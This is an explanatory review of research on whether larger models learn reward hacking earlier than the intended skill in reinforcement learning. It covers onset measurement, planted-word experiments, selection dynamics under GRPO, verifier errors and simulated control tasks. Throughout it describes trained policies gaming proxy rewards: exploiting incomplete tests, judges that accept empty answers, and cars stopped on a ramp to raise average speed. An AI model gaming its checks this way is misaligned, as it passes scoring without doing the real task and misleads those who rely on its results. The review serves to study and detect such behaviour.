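# Does scale make specification gaming appear earlier than the intended skill in reinforcement learning?

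## The question and how timing is measured

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or person scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible output or action, and they call each sampled attempt a rollout. Much recent work on language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts on the same prompt and reinforces each according to how far its score exceeds the others' average.

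Training maximises a score, called the proxy reward, that is rarely the thing the designers want. Someone who wants a correct program can usually check only whether it passes some tests, and someone who wants a good medical answer may have to rely on another language model's grade. The program or model that assigns the proxy reward is called the verifier, or the judge if it is a language model. Researchers also compute a true reward, a better measure of the intended task, which they use only for evaluation. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, reward overoptimization and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives. It also reports that a high proxy reward usually goes with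 real quality early in training but stops doing so under strong optimisation.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing well enough. Its agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed this to reward shaping, in which designers give small rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Here the small rewards changed which behaviour was best. Circling scored more than any normal way of completing the course, so further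 training on the same score did not favour a return to racing.

OpenAI described how the trained agent behaved. A final score cannot show whether the agent had learned to race before it found the lagoon, or whether a larger network would have found the lagoon sooner, because both questions are about the course of training.

### Three lines on one chart

Answering these questions requires measurements at regular intervals during the training run. A useful chart plots the proxy reward, the true reward, and the exploit rate (the share of rollouts that use an exploit) against training steps.

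For example, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights; "14B") on programming problems. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and the true reward came from the complete set. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86, which on its own would have suggested a successful run. But the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the exploit rate rose late in the run towards 0.65.

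Such a chart shows three points in training. Exploit onset is the first step at which the exploit rate reaches a stated threshold. Skill onset is the first step at which the rate of genuine solutions does the same. The true-reward peak is the step after which more training on the proxy makes the model worse at the real task.

### What "earlier" can mean

The claim that scale makes specification gaming appear earlier can mean three different things. It can mean that larger models reach exploit onset at an earlier training step than smaller ones. It can mean that, within a single run, larger models reach exploit onset before skill onset. Or it can mean that only models above some size find the exploit at all.

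Some invented numbers show how far these can separate:

| Invented example | Skill onset | Exploit onset | Gap | Exploit onset ÷ skill onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | step 200 | step 300 | 100 steps | 1.5 |
| Large model | step 50 | step 120 | 70 steps | 2.4 |

The large model learns both the task and the exploit sooner than the small model, reaching the exploit 180 steps earlier. Gaming therefore appears earlier in absolute terms, but both models still learn the task first. Whether the exploit follows the skill more closely in the large model depends on how the gap is measured, because it is smaller in steps but larger as a ratio.

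The distinction affects how developers should train and test models. If larger models reach the exploit at an earlier step but still learn the skill first, a developer can stop training sooner and keep a model that has the skill. If the exploit comes before the skill, stopping early won't help, and the developer has to change the reward. If the exploit appears only above some size, pilot runs on smaller models won't reveal it.

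A finite run can also leave it unclear whether a model would eventually exploit its reward often. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained models with an insecure verifier and tracked the difference between its rewards and those of a secure one. That difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, so the intended skill developed ahead of the exploit. The group could not produce high exploit rates in any run it could feasibly study. Such a result may mean that high rates would never appear or only that they had not appeared yet, and this ambiguity especially affects claims about a size threshold.

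### The choice of clock

Most papers measure timing in training steps, where one step is one update of the model's weights, but the amount of experience in a step can vary. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that exploits could take over in fewer steps when more rollouts were sampled per prompt, probably because a rare trick has more chances to turn up in each step.

Counting samples deals with part of this. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5B model against language-model judges, some of which wrongly accept empty answers such as a lone opening bracket. Before an exploit took hold, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded samples of it. The number that one step is expected to supply at the start of training is

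N × p × a,

where N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the exploit's starting frequency (how often the model produces it before reinforcement learning begins) and a is the share of those attempts that the judge accepts. Onset steps scaled close to one over this product. Suppose, to take invented values for p and a, that a model produces the exploit 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of attempts. With the 256 rollouts per step of these experiments, that yields about three rewarded samples per step, and 400 of them take some 130 steps at a constant rate (fewer in practice, because the rate climbs as training reinforces the exploit). Halve the starting frequency and the onset step roughly doubles, although the number of rewarded samples required has not changed.

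Measuring time by compute gives yet another result, because each training step uses more compute in a larger model. In the run totals that Deng and colleagues report, a step of a 4B model took roughly three to five times the processor time of a step of a 0.6B model. At that ratio, the large model's 120 steps in the invented example above would use as much compute as 360 to 600 of the small model's steps, and the small model needs only 300. The large model therefore games the reward earlier when time is measured in steps, but later when it is measured in compute. Something similar happens with ordinary learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models learn mathematics more efficiently, but that at equal compute a 32B model at first outperformed a 72B one, because its steps used less compute and it could take more of them.

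A fourth way to measure timing is KL distance, which measures how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared policies with 1.2B and 6B parameters and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same KL distance in both. But the 6B policy had moved less far after the same number of steps, which implies that its peak came later when counted in steps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warn against using KL distance to compare different optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL distance than sampling many answers and keeping the best.

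Within one run, the skill and the exploit appear in the same order under any measure of training time that only increases. In this one respect, a finding that the exploit came before the skill is more robust than a finding that a larger model reached the exploit at an earlier step.

### When has gaming begun?

An onset date also depends on the threshold, and papers set it in very different places.

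Lyu and colleagues use a low threshold for onset, requiring the exploit rate to be at least 5 percentage points above its level at step 0 in two successive evaluations. This catches gaming early, but because it subtracts the exploit rate from before training, a model that exploits the flaw heavily from the start may show no onset. A small rise also does not mean that the exploit will last. In three of their runs, a second exploit had replaced the first by step 300.

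Beigi and colleagues require an exploit rate of 25% at two successive evaluations, which filters out brief spikes. Their model met that condition around step 164, about sixty steps after its true reward began to fall. Their definition of an exploit probably explains part of the delay. A program counts only if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Before outright cheating became dominant, a growing share of programs passed the incomplete tests but only partly satisfied the complete ones, and none of these counted.

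Deng and colleagues use a threshold of half of all rollouts, which marks the point where gaming dominates. This threshold misses an exploit that settles at 40%, as well as one that has almost reached half when the run ends. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company secretly rewarded a 1B model for using particular words. One of the words, "Tuesday", had reached 47.7% of responses at step 100 and was still climbing when the run ended, so the results table lists it as not having reached half. For runs that never reach the threshold, Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset. This simplifies the statistics, but it assigns an onset date to runs in which no onset was observed.

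The remaining approach doesn't measure an exploit rate. It looks for a divergence between proxy and true reward, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward flattens or falls. It needs no list of known exploits, so it can detect ones that nobody anticipated. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove the divergence, so the approach still works when a judge is consistently too generous.

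Divergence alone does not identify its cause. EleutherAI found that many of its gaps between secure and insecure rewards came from programs that were genuine attempts but had bugs that incomplete tests missed. The true reward can also peak long after gaming has started. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on medical questions with a weak judge, and the model's score on an external benchmark peaked at step 200. But in the first evaluation window, a panel of stronger judges already rejected 39% of the grading criteria that the weak judge had newly credited. Real improvement had outweighed the gaming, and the true-reward curve showed only the net result.

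Requiring two signals at once still leaves the measured onset dependent on arbitrary thresholds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) requires both a reward gap and a visible shortcut, and reports onsets from step 301 to step 443 in a single run, depending on which of twelve pairs of thresholds is applied. Onset steps from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Even within one experiment, the threshold can determine which model counts as earlier if one model's exploit rate starts rising early but climbs slowly, while the other's starts late and climbs steeply.

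### Final exploit rates and parameter counts

Much of the evidence on model size consists of exploit rates at the end of training, each of which is only one point on a model's training curve. If two models both finish at 90%, one may have crossed a given threshold at step 50 and the other at step 350. A model that finishes at 10% may have levelled off there, or its rate might have risen steeply with more training.

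Extending a training run can help show whether a low rate of gaming is final, but it doesn't show when the gaming began. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) saw less gaming when they trained on easier coding problems. They extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the exploit was just slow to spread, and the rates barely changed. Comparing final results across model sizes doesn't show when gaming began either. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their measure of wrongly given credit rose by about 25 points by the final checkpoint at 7B, 14B and 32B, but the rise could have started at quite different times at each size.

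A separate difficulty is that models with more parameters are not always more capable when their training data or design differ. Researchers vary parameter count because it is easy to vary, but the worry behind the question is about capability. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight off-the-shelf models with reinforcement learning on number puzzles with a flawed check. Only a 3B general model and a 7B coding model learned to exploit the flaw. Llama 3.1 8B, larger than either, did not learn the exploit even after preparatory training that led other models of about its size to learn it.

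How often a model produces an exploit before training can also affect timing more than model size does. In the Prime Intellect experiments, the same 1B model took 11 steps to reach half of responses for a word it already used 7.81% of the time, and 45 steps for a word it used 0.31% of the time. A larger model may therefore find an exploit sooner only because it produced that exploit more often at the start. Comparisons within one model family, under one training recipe, come closest to isolating the effect of size. They need several runs per size, because Deng and colleagues found that exploit onset varied substantially between repeated runs of the same recipe.

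## Planted exploits in 1B and 3B models: how a rare behaviour takes over

Prime Intellect's hidden-word experiments show how a rare behaviour spreads. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, for 100 steps on short writing tasks. A typical prompt asked for a few sentences on the benefits of exercise and listed rules that a program could check, such as no commas, only lowercase letters and exactly five sentences. Following the rules earned a visible reward. The hidden reward went to any response that contained one arbitrary word, such as "silver". Training maximised a weighted sum of the two:

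combined reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward,

where w is the weight of the hidden part. The combined reward is the proxy reward here, and the visible reward serves as the true reward. The exploit rate is simply the share of responses that contain the word, so nobody has to judge whether a given response is gaming. The drawback is that the set-up is artificial. The same word pays on every prompt, whereas a loophole in a set of program tests may work on some problems and not on others.

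### Rare words take longer

To test the effect of starting frequency, the company dropped the rules and asked for a story about an ancient forest. It picked words that the untrained model used at very different rates and rewarded one of them in each run.

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps until half of responses contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
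| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays an exploit but doesn't prevent it. Even "Tuesday", which has no natural place in a forest story, was in almost half of responses when its run ended. The company also says the relation between frequency and delay flattens below 1%. That fits the near-tie between "ocean" and "copper", but the rest of the column shows the opposite. The fivefold drop in frequency from "forgotten" to "midnight" adds 7 steps to the delay, while the next drop, of just over threefold, adds 26.

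The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. All six frequencies are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect counted words in 640 responses. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from below 0.01% to almost 0.9%. Prime Intellect gives one figure per condition and does not state how many seeds (repeated runs with different random choices) it used or how much the results varied.

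### Competition from the task

In another set of runs the company kept the word "silver" and the prompts fixed and changed how the visible reward was calculated.

| Visible reward | What happened to it in training | Steps until half of responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only if every rule is met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
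| Pays if any one rule is met | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit took over soonest when the model could not improve its visible reward, either because the task was out of reach or because the model had already mastered it. Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited learning signal. Each rollout gives the training algorithm little more information than whether it did better or worse than its group. Most of that information concerns the rules when responses differ in how well they follow them, but when all the responses score the same on the rules, only the hidden word makes some score higher than others.

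The explanation fits the broad pattern but not the last two rows. The visible reward improved more with all the rules than with seven, but the word took over sooner, by 19 steps. Either some other property of the tasks matters or single runs vary by that much.

A related run shows that a rule against the exploit can fail. The company forbade the letter "v", which ruled out "silver". But many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule also limited how high the visible reward could go. Once that reward stopped rising, the model broke the rule and earned the hidden reward.

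If competition works in this way, the effect of scale depends on the task. A large model may already solve a task that a small model would improve at gradually, which would leave only the exploit to learn. Scale could instead hold the exploit back when a task is too hard for the small model but learnable for the large one.

### The 1B model against the 3B model

Prime Intellect repeated one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B. It trained both models on the "silver" reward under three conditions: with no system message (a standing instruction placed before the prompt), with a message forbidding metals and metallic colours as subjects, and with a message permitting the model to optimise for any scoring pattern.

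| System message | Exploit onset, 1B | Exploit onset, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | step 64 | step 66 |
| Do not write about metals | step 41 | step 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring pattern | step 51 | none within 100 steps |

Onset here means that the word passes 50% of responses and stays there. The larger model reached it later in all three conditions, contrary to the claim about scale. But the evidence is weak, because the models differed by only two steps without a system message, while two 1B results from apparently near-identical conditions differed by six (58 steps in the previous table and 64 in this one). The system message affected onset much more than model size did. Forbidding metals made the exploit appear 23 steps earlier in the 1B model, perhaps because mentioning metals made "silver" more likely from the start.

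Prime Intellect attributes the slower onset at 3B to the larger model's greater capacity to keep improving at the visible task. It does not report how often each model wrote "silver" before training, so a difference there could also explain the result. It also does not report when each model learned the task, so the comparison can show whether the larger model reaches the exploit at an earlier step, but not whether it does so before learning the task.

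### A simple model of selection

A simplified mathematical model can show how a starting frequency turns into a delay. It is an illustration and leaves out much of real training. Suppose that a policy answers a single prompt with one of several behaviours, and that behaviour i has probability pᵢ and earns reward rᵢ. Training changes the probabilities at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = η pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄),

where t counts training steps, η sets the speed of learning and r̄ is the policy's average reward at that moment. A behaviour that earns more than the average becomes more common, in proportion to how common it already is. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it for competing types in a population. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats it as what standard learning rules become when each update is very small, a result it credits to Börgers and Sarin (1997). The bracket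 also corresponds to GRPO's comparison of each rollout with its group, the default in Prime Intellect's training software, although the company does not name the algorithm behind its word experiments.

Now let one behaviour, with probability p, earn 1 while everything else earns 0. The average reward is then p, and the equation becomes dp/dt = ηp(1 − p). It is easier to follow the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal 0 at 50% and about −4.6 at 1%. Their rate of change is

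d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = (dp/dt) / (p(1 − p)) = η,

so they rise by the same amount at every step. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes as long as going from 1% to 9%, although on a chart of the exploit rate the first change is almost invisible. A flat early curve does not show that an exploit is absent.

Prime Intellect's "silver" runs had roughly this shape. The share of responses containing the word stayed near zero for a while, then climbed to about half in some 20 steps. A behaviour goes from 1% to 50% in 20 steps if its log-odds rise by 0.23 per step. The hidden reward varied most between rollouts within two steps of takeoff, when the word was in 34% to 58% of responses. This follows from the variance of a yes-or-no reward, which is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that earn it, and peaks when p is 50%.

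The forest words are a better test, because the model predicts the same rise per step for all of them. "Forgotten" started at log-odds of −2.47 and took 11 steps to reach 0, a rise of 0.22 per step. "Midnight" started at −4.14 and took 18 steps, a rise of 0.23 per step. The prediction fails for words that started below 1% probability, since "ocean" and "copper" rose by only 0.12 to 0.13 per step, and "Tuesday" by about 0.06 up to step 100.

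Sampling explains part of the shortfall. A step can reinforce only the behaviours that appear in it. These runs used a batch size of 128, which means 128 rollouts per step according to *Advanced Configurations*, the manual for Prime Intellect's training service. If the word appears in a rollout with probability p, the chance that at least one of the 128 contains it is 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸. At the starting frequencies, this is about 87% for "midnight", 45% for "ocean", 33% for "copper" and 18% for "Tuesday", so at first roughly four out of five steps could not reinforce "Tuesday".

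If the log-odds rise by 0.23 on each step where the word appears and don't change on the others, the expected delays are roughly 27 steps for "ocean", 32 for "copper" and 46 for "Tuesday". The actual delays were 44, 45 and over 100, so the steps where the word didn't appear cannot fully explain them.

The rest may come from the strength of each update. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent changes each logit at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is the option's probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The extra factor pᵢ makes the push on rare behaviours much weaker than it is under the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives an update that removes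 this factor, but the usual training methods keep it.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding rule for GRPO. Standard GRPO also divides each rollout's advantage over its group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When an exploit is rare, that deviation is small, so dividing by it partly offsets the weak update. The exploit's log-odds then rise at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the exploit's probability, compared with p(1 − p) under plain softmax gradient ascent.

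The next table compares the three rules with the observed delays. Each rule has one free setting, the speed of learning, chosen here so that "forgotten" takes 11 steps.

| Word | Observed | Replicator equation | GRPO with division | Plain softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 44 | 23 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 45 | 25 | 62 | 218 |
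| Tuesday | over 100 | 28 | 88 | 431 |

The GRPO rule fits best overall, but a handful of single runs with uncertain starting frequencies is not enough to determine which rule applies. Dividing by the standard deviation would also help explain the results on task difficulty. When responses differ in how well they follow the task's rules, the combined reward has a larger standard deviation, and the hidden word's share of each update shrinks. The current default in Prime Intellect's software omits the division, but common optimisers limit the size of each update, which can have a similar effect.

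Rad and colleagues point out that a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero, and this holds for all of these rules. Language models rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero, but a low enough probability has the same effect in a finite run. If an exploit turns up once in a million responses, the 12,800 rollouts of a 100-step run have about a 1.3% chance of containing it. A size threshold could therefore appear simply because small models almost never produce the exploit.

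### When the exploit competes with a genuine solution

The forest prompt offered the model little reward apart from that for the hidden word. In the cases that matter in practice, a genuine solution also earns reward, often exactly as much as the exploit. For example, a program that passes the tests legitimately and one that games them both count as passes.

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio of the exploit's probability to the genuine solution's changes at the rate η(r_exploit − r_genuine). When the rewards are equal, this rate is zero and the ratio stays constant. For example, if the exploit starts at 1% and the genuine solution at 4%, both grow twentyfold as training eliminates the failing answers, leaving 20% exploits and 80% genuine solutions.

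Plain softmax gradient ascent gives a different result, because the extra factor pᵢ favours the more common behaviour. From the same start, exploits fall from 20% of accepted answers to about 7% by the time the verifier accepts half of all answers, and to under 1% by the time it accepts 99%. If the exploit starts at 4% and the genuine solution at 1%, the genuine solution's share shrinks in the same way. Rad and colleagues prove more generally that under GRPO, among equally rewarded behaviours, the one with the highest initial probability eventually takes over. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that GRPO and related methods tend to concentrate probability on a single strategy.

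More reassuringly, Rad and colleagues also find that verifier errors slow learning without changing its outcome, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. They confirmed this threshold by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3B model learning to write Python. But they assume that all incorrect answers are equally likely to be accepted. An exploit is an incorrect answer that passes nearly every time, and a verifier that accepts it can still look reliable on average.

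The table below applies the selection model to scale, using invented starting frequencies for a weak model and two possible strong ones. The exploit and the genuine solution both earn a reward of 1, and failures earn 0. Frequencies follow the replicator equation with η = 0.23, and the onset of each behaviour is the point where it reaches 10% of responses.

| Invented model | Exploit at start | Genuine solution at start | Exploit onset | Skill onset | Final exploit rate |
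|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5% | 2% | step 16 | step 8 | 20% |
| Strong A | 1% | 8% | step 20 | step 2 | 11% |
| Strong B | 6% | 4% | step 3 | step 5 | 60% |

Both strong models start with higher frequencies of the exploit and the genuine solution than the weak model. In strong A, scale has doubled the exploit's starting frequency but quadrupled the solution's. The exploit arrives later than in the weak model because most of the probability lost by failures goes to genuine solutions. In strong B, scale has raised the exploit's frequency twelvefold and the solution's only twofold, so the exploit arrives much sooner and before the skill. The outcome depends on which starting frequency scale raises more. Plain softmax gradient ascent would widen the difference. The exploit would peak at 2% to 3% of responses in the weak model and strong A, never reaching the threshold, but would come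 to dominate in strong B.

### Unequal rewards and learning across prompts

Equal reward is a special case, because a genuine attempt at a hard problem often fails, while a good exploit works every time. If we treat honest attempts as a single behaviour that succeeds 60% of the time, they earn 0.6 on average and the exploit earns 1. With η = 0.23, the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to honest attempts then rises by 0.092 per step. An exploit that starts out ten times rarer than honest attempts becomes equally common after 25 steps, or after 100 steps if a larger model succeeds 90% of the time. Greater skill can therefore delay an exploit even when its starting frequency stays the same.

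The selection model also treats behaviours as separate and covers only one prompt at a time. In a real network, every update changes parameters that all answers share. Rewarding "Tuesday" in Prime Intellect's forest stories raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, apparently because the language model shifted towards a kind of adventure story in which a weekday could plausibly appear. Rewarding "copper", which fits into a forest story as a copper key, barely affected other words.

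Huang and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a strategy, grouping answers by how an update on one changes the probability of the others. Among correct answers to mathematics problems, they found that those using the same solution method reinforced one another far more than those using different methods.

Model families also differ in how readily they generalise an exploit from one prompt to another. EleutherAI trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 models on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and saw less gaming than expected. It suspects this is because these models tend not to generalise from exploiting one problem to exploiting others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily in fine-tuning experiments. A planted word needs no such generalisation because it is rewarded on every prompt, so gaming may have begun at an earlier training step in Prime Intellect's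 runs than it would with an equally rare but realistic exploit. In some experiments with language-model judges, exploits spread across questions more easily than the skill did, which would give them an advantage not reflected in their starting frequency.

### When rising acceptance lowers correctness

In the selection model with equal rewards, an exploit never reduces the number of correct answers. Both kinds grow until failures disappear. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show what has to change for training to make a policy worse at its task. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check supplies the reward.) They assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some exploits. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits. Correctness is then p(1 − q), and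 it falls exactly when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left-hand side is the correctness lost because exploits make up a larger share of accepted answers, and the right-hand side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of answers and 30% of those are exploits. If acceptance rises by one percentage point, correctness rises by 0.7 points, and an increase of about 0.9 points in the exploit share cancels that gain.

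Whether the exploit share rises depends on how the parameters connect the answers. For any group of answers there is a direction in which small parameter changes make the group more likely. Writing these directions as s_E for exploits, s_C for correct answers and s_R for rejected ones, Moya and colleagues prove that the exploit share grows exactly when

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q |s_E − s_C|² > 0.

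The second term is never negative, and if the directions stay fixed, it increases with q because exploits contribute more to each update as the policy produces more of them. The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. For example, learning the format that the verifier expects might help exploits most. When the first term is negative, it can hold exploits back.

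Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a small simulation with eight prompts, 48 possible answers to each and four shared parameters. The verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start. In the main version, the first term began at −1 and the second at 4q, so the exploit share should grow from any starting value above 25%. Correctness rose throughout when exploits started at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when they started at 50%. Stopping at the true-reward peak would have helped in the 30% run but not in the 50% run, which had no peak after the start.

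In the 30% run, exploits began as the minority. Plain softmax gradient ascent with separate logits would have reduced their share, but the shared parameters increased it. The researchers then kept the same starting frequencies and changed only the features of the rejected answers. In one version correctness began to fall almost at once, and in another it never fell. Starting frequency alone therefore does not determine when an exploit takes over, and coding experiments with 0.6B and 4B models also support this conclusion.

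Moya and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in a language model by training Qwen2-0.5B to convert six digits into a twelve-digit answer using a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but an error elsewhere, so copying the hint was an exploit. After preparatory training on examples of correct answers, exploits and rejected answers, the model gave 30.5% correct answers and 39.1% exploits. Twenty rounds of GRPO, with 16 responses in each, raised the share of answers the verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4% and cut the share that were correct to 2.2%. Both shares moved in the same directions in all five seeds. A second starting mixture, with 31.2% correct answers and 49.2% exploits, ended at 0.5% correct.

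Both mixtures began with more exploits than correct answers, so the results are consistent with the rule that the more common behaviour takes over. The experiments did not test mixtures that began with more correct answers. They also used only one model size, and a different preparatory mixture may change how the parameters connect answers as well as how often each kind appears.

Their analysis also limits how exploit onset can be measured. If the verifier rewards exploits and correct answers equally, a run in which every accepted answer is correct and a run full of exploits can leave identical records of prompts, answers and rewards. No monitor that uses only those records is guaranteed to detect exploits, however long training continues, so a guarantee requires some outside information about correctness.

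Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers to find out whether they were really correct. They used the results to estimate which parameter changes make exploits more likely, removed the part of that estimate that would also lower acceptance, and moved the parameters in the opposite direction. Auditing every accepted answer raised the same model's share of correct answers from 30.5% to 97.2%. Auditing a quarter of them, or about 72 per run, raised it to 95.2%.

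## Simulated control tasks: traffic, epidemic policy and gridworlds

The two models in Prime Intellect's comparison differed only threefold in size. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The claim that capability drives specification gaming comes mainly from their experiments. The networks were small controllers trained from random weights, so unlike language models they had no prior knowledge of the tasks or the exploits.

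### Four environments and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars that share the road with simulated human drivers. In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent uses test results to decide each day whether to tighten, relax or keep social-distancing rules. In the third environment, the agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues trained the agents with standard algorithms, using proximal policy optimization for traffic and the epidemic, soft actor-critic for insulin and IMPALA for Riverraid.

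They then wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards. Some weight the right considerations incorrectly, some replace the intended quantity with a related one, and one measures traffic on only part of the road.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
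| Traffic | Rewards high average speed in place of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health costs too little weight | No | – |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

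True reward fell as size increased in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt shifts phase transitions, capability thresholds at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and true reward drops sharply. Three of the four come from the same traffic simulator, so the four are not independent.

### Cars that stop on the ramp

The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the autonomous cars into the traffic, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp and never merged them. The vehicles already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

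Average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. As an invented example, suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, each with five kilometres to go. If the two cars merge, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 250 seconds. If the two cars stop on the ramp, the other 18 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 200 seconds. Average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, but if the two cars are still waiting when the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds, the average commute rises from 250 seconds to at least 280.

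Pan and colleagues don't establish why behavior changes so suddenly as the networks get larger. One plausible reason is that the agent gains only by stopping the car completely, because a car that creeps along the ramp and then merges slowly probably holds up the highway more than one that merges well. It is also unclear what the extra parameters contribute. Braking and staying still is about the simplest thing a controller can do, and a small network could presumably represent it. If so, the small networks could have carried out the exploit but failed to find it during training.

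### Is every fall in true reward gaming?

In the epidemic simulator, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. The true reward also included a political penalty, because the public may resent restrictions imposed before an outbreak is visible. In the insulin task, the true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits saved.

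The epidemic and patient results are weaker examples of specification gaming than the stopped cars, because a car that never leaves the ramp fails at its task under almost any definition. The larger networks controlled the epidemic and protected the patient better than the smaller ones did, but they lost true reward because Pan and colleagues defined it to include a cost that the proxy left out.

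Riverraid is a counterexample, because both the proxy and the true reward rose with network size. One proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's own score, which includes points for destroying enemies. Larger networks steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so their scores rose even though the proxy discouraged shooting. Some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulation runs on, which kept the plane alive without shooting, but this did not reverse the overall trend. Whether scale lowers the true reward therefore depends on what a stronger agent can do with the particular flaw.

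### What the size comparisons show about timing

Each point on the plots of reward against size is a trained agent, so the plots don't show when any agent began to exploit its reward, or whether the smaller networks would have learned to stop the cars with more training. They do support a size threshold for a given amount of training (coding models show a comparable one between 1.5B and 7B parameters). A developer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have predicted that the larger ones wouldn't stop the cars either. Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and propose a task for testing methods that detect aberrant policies.

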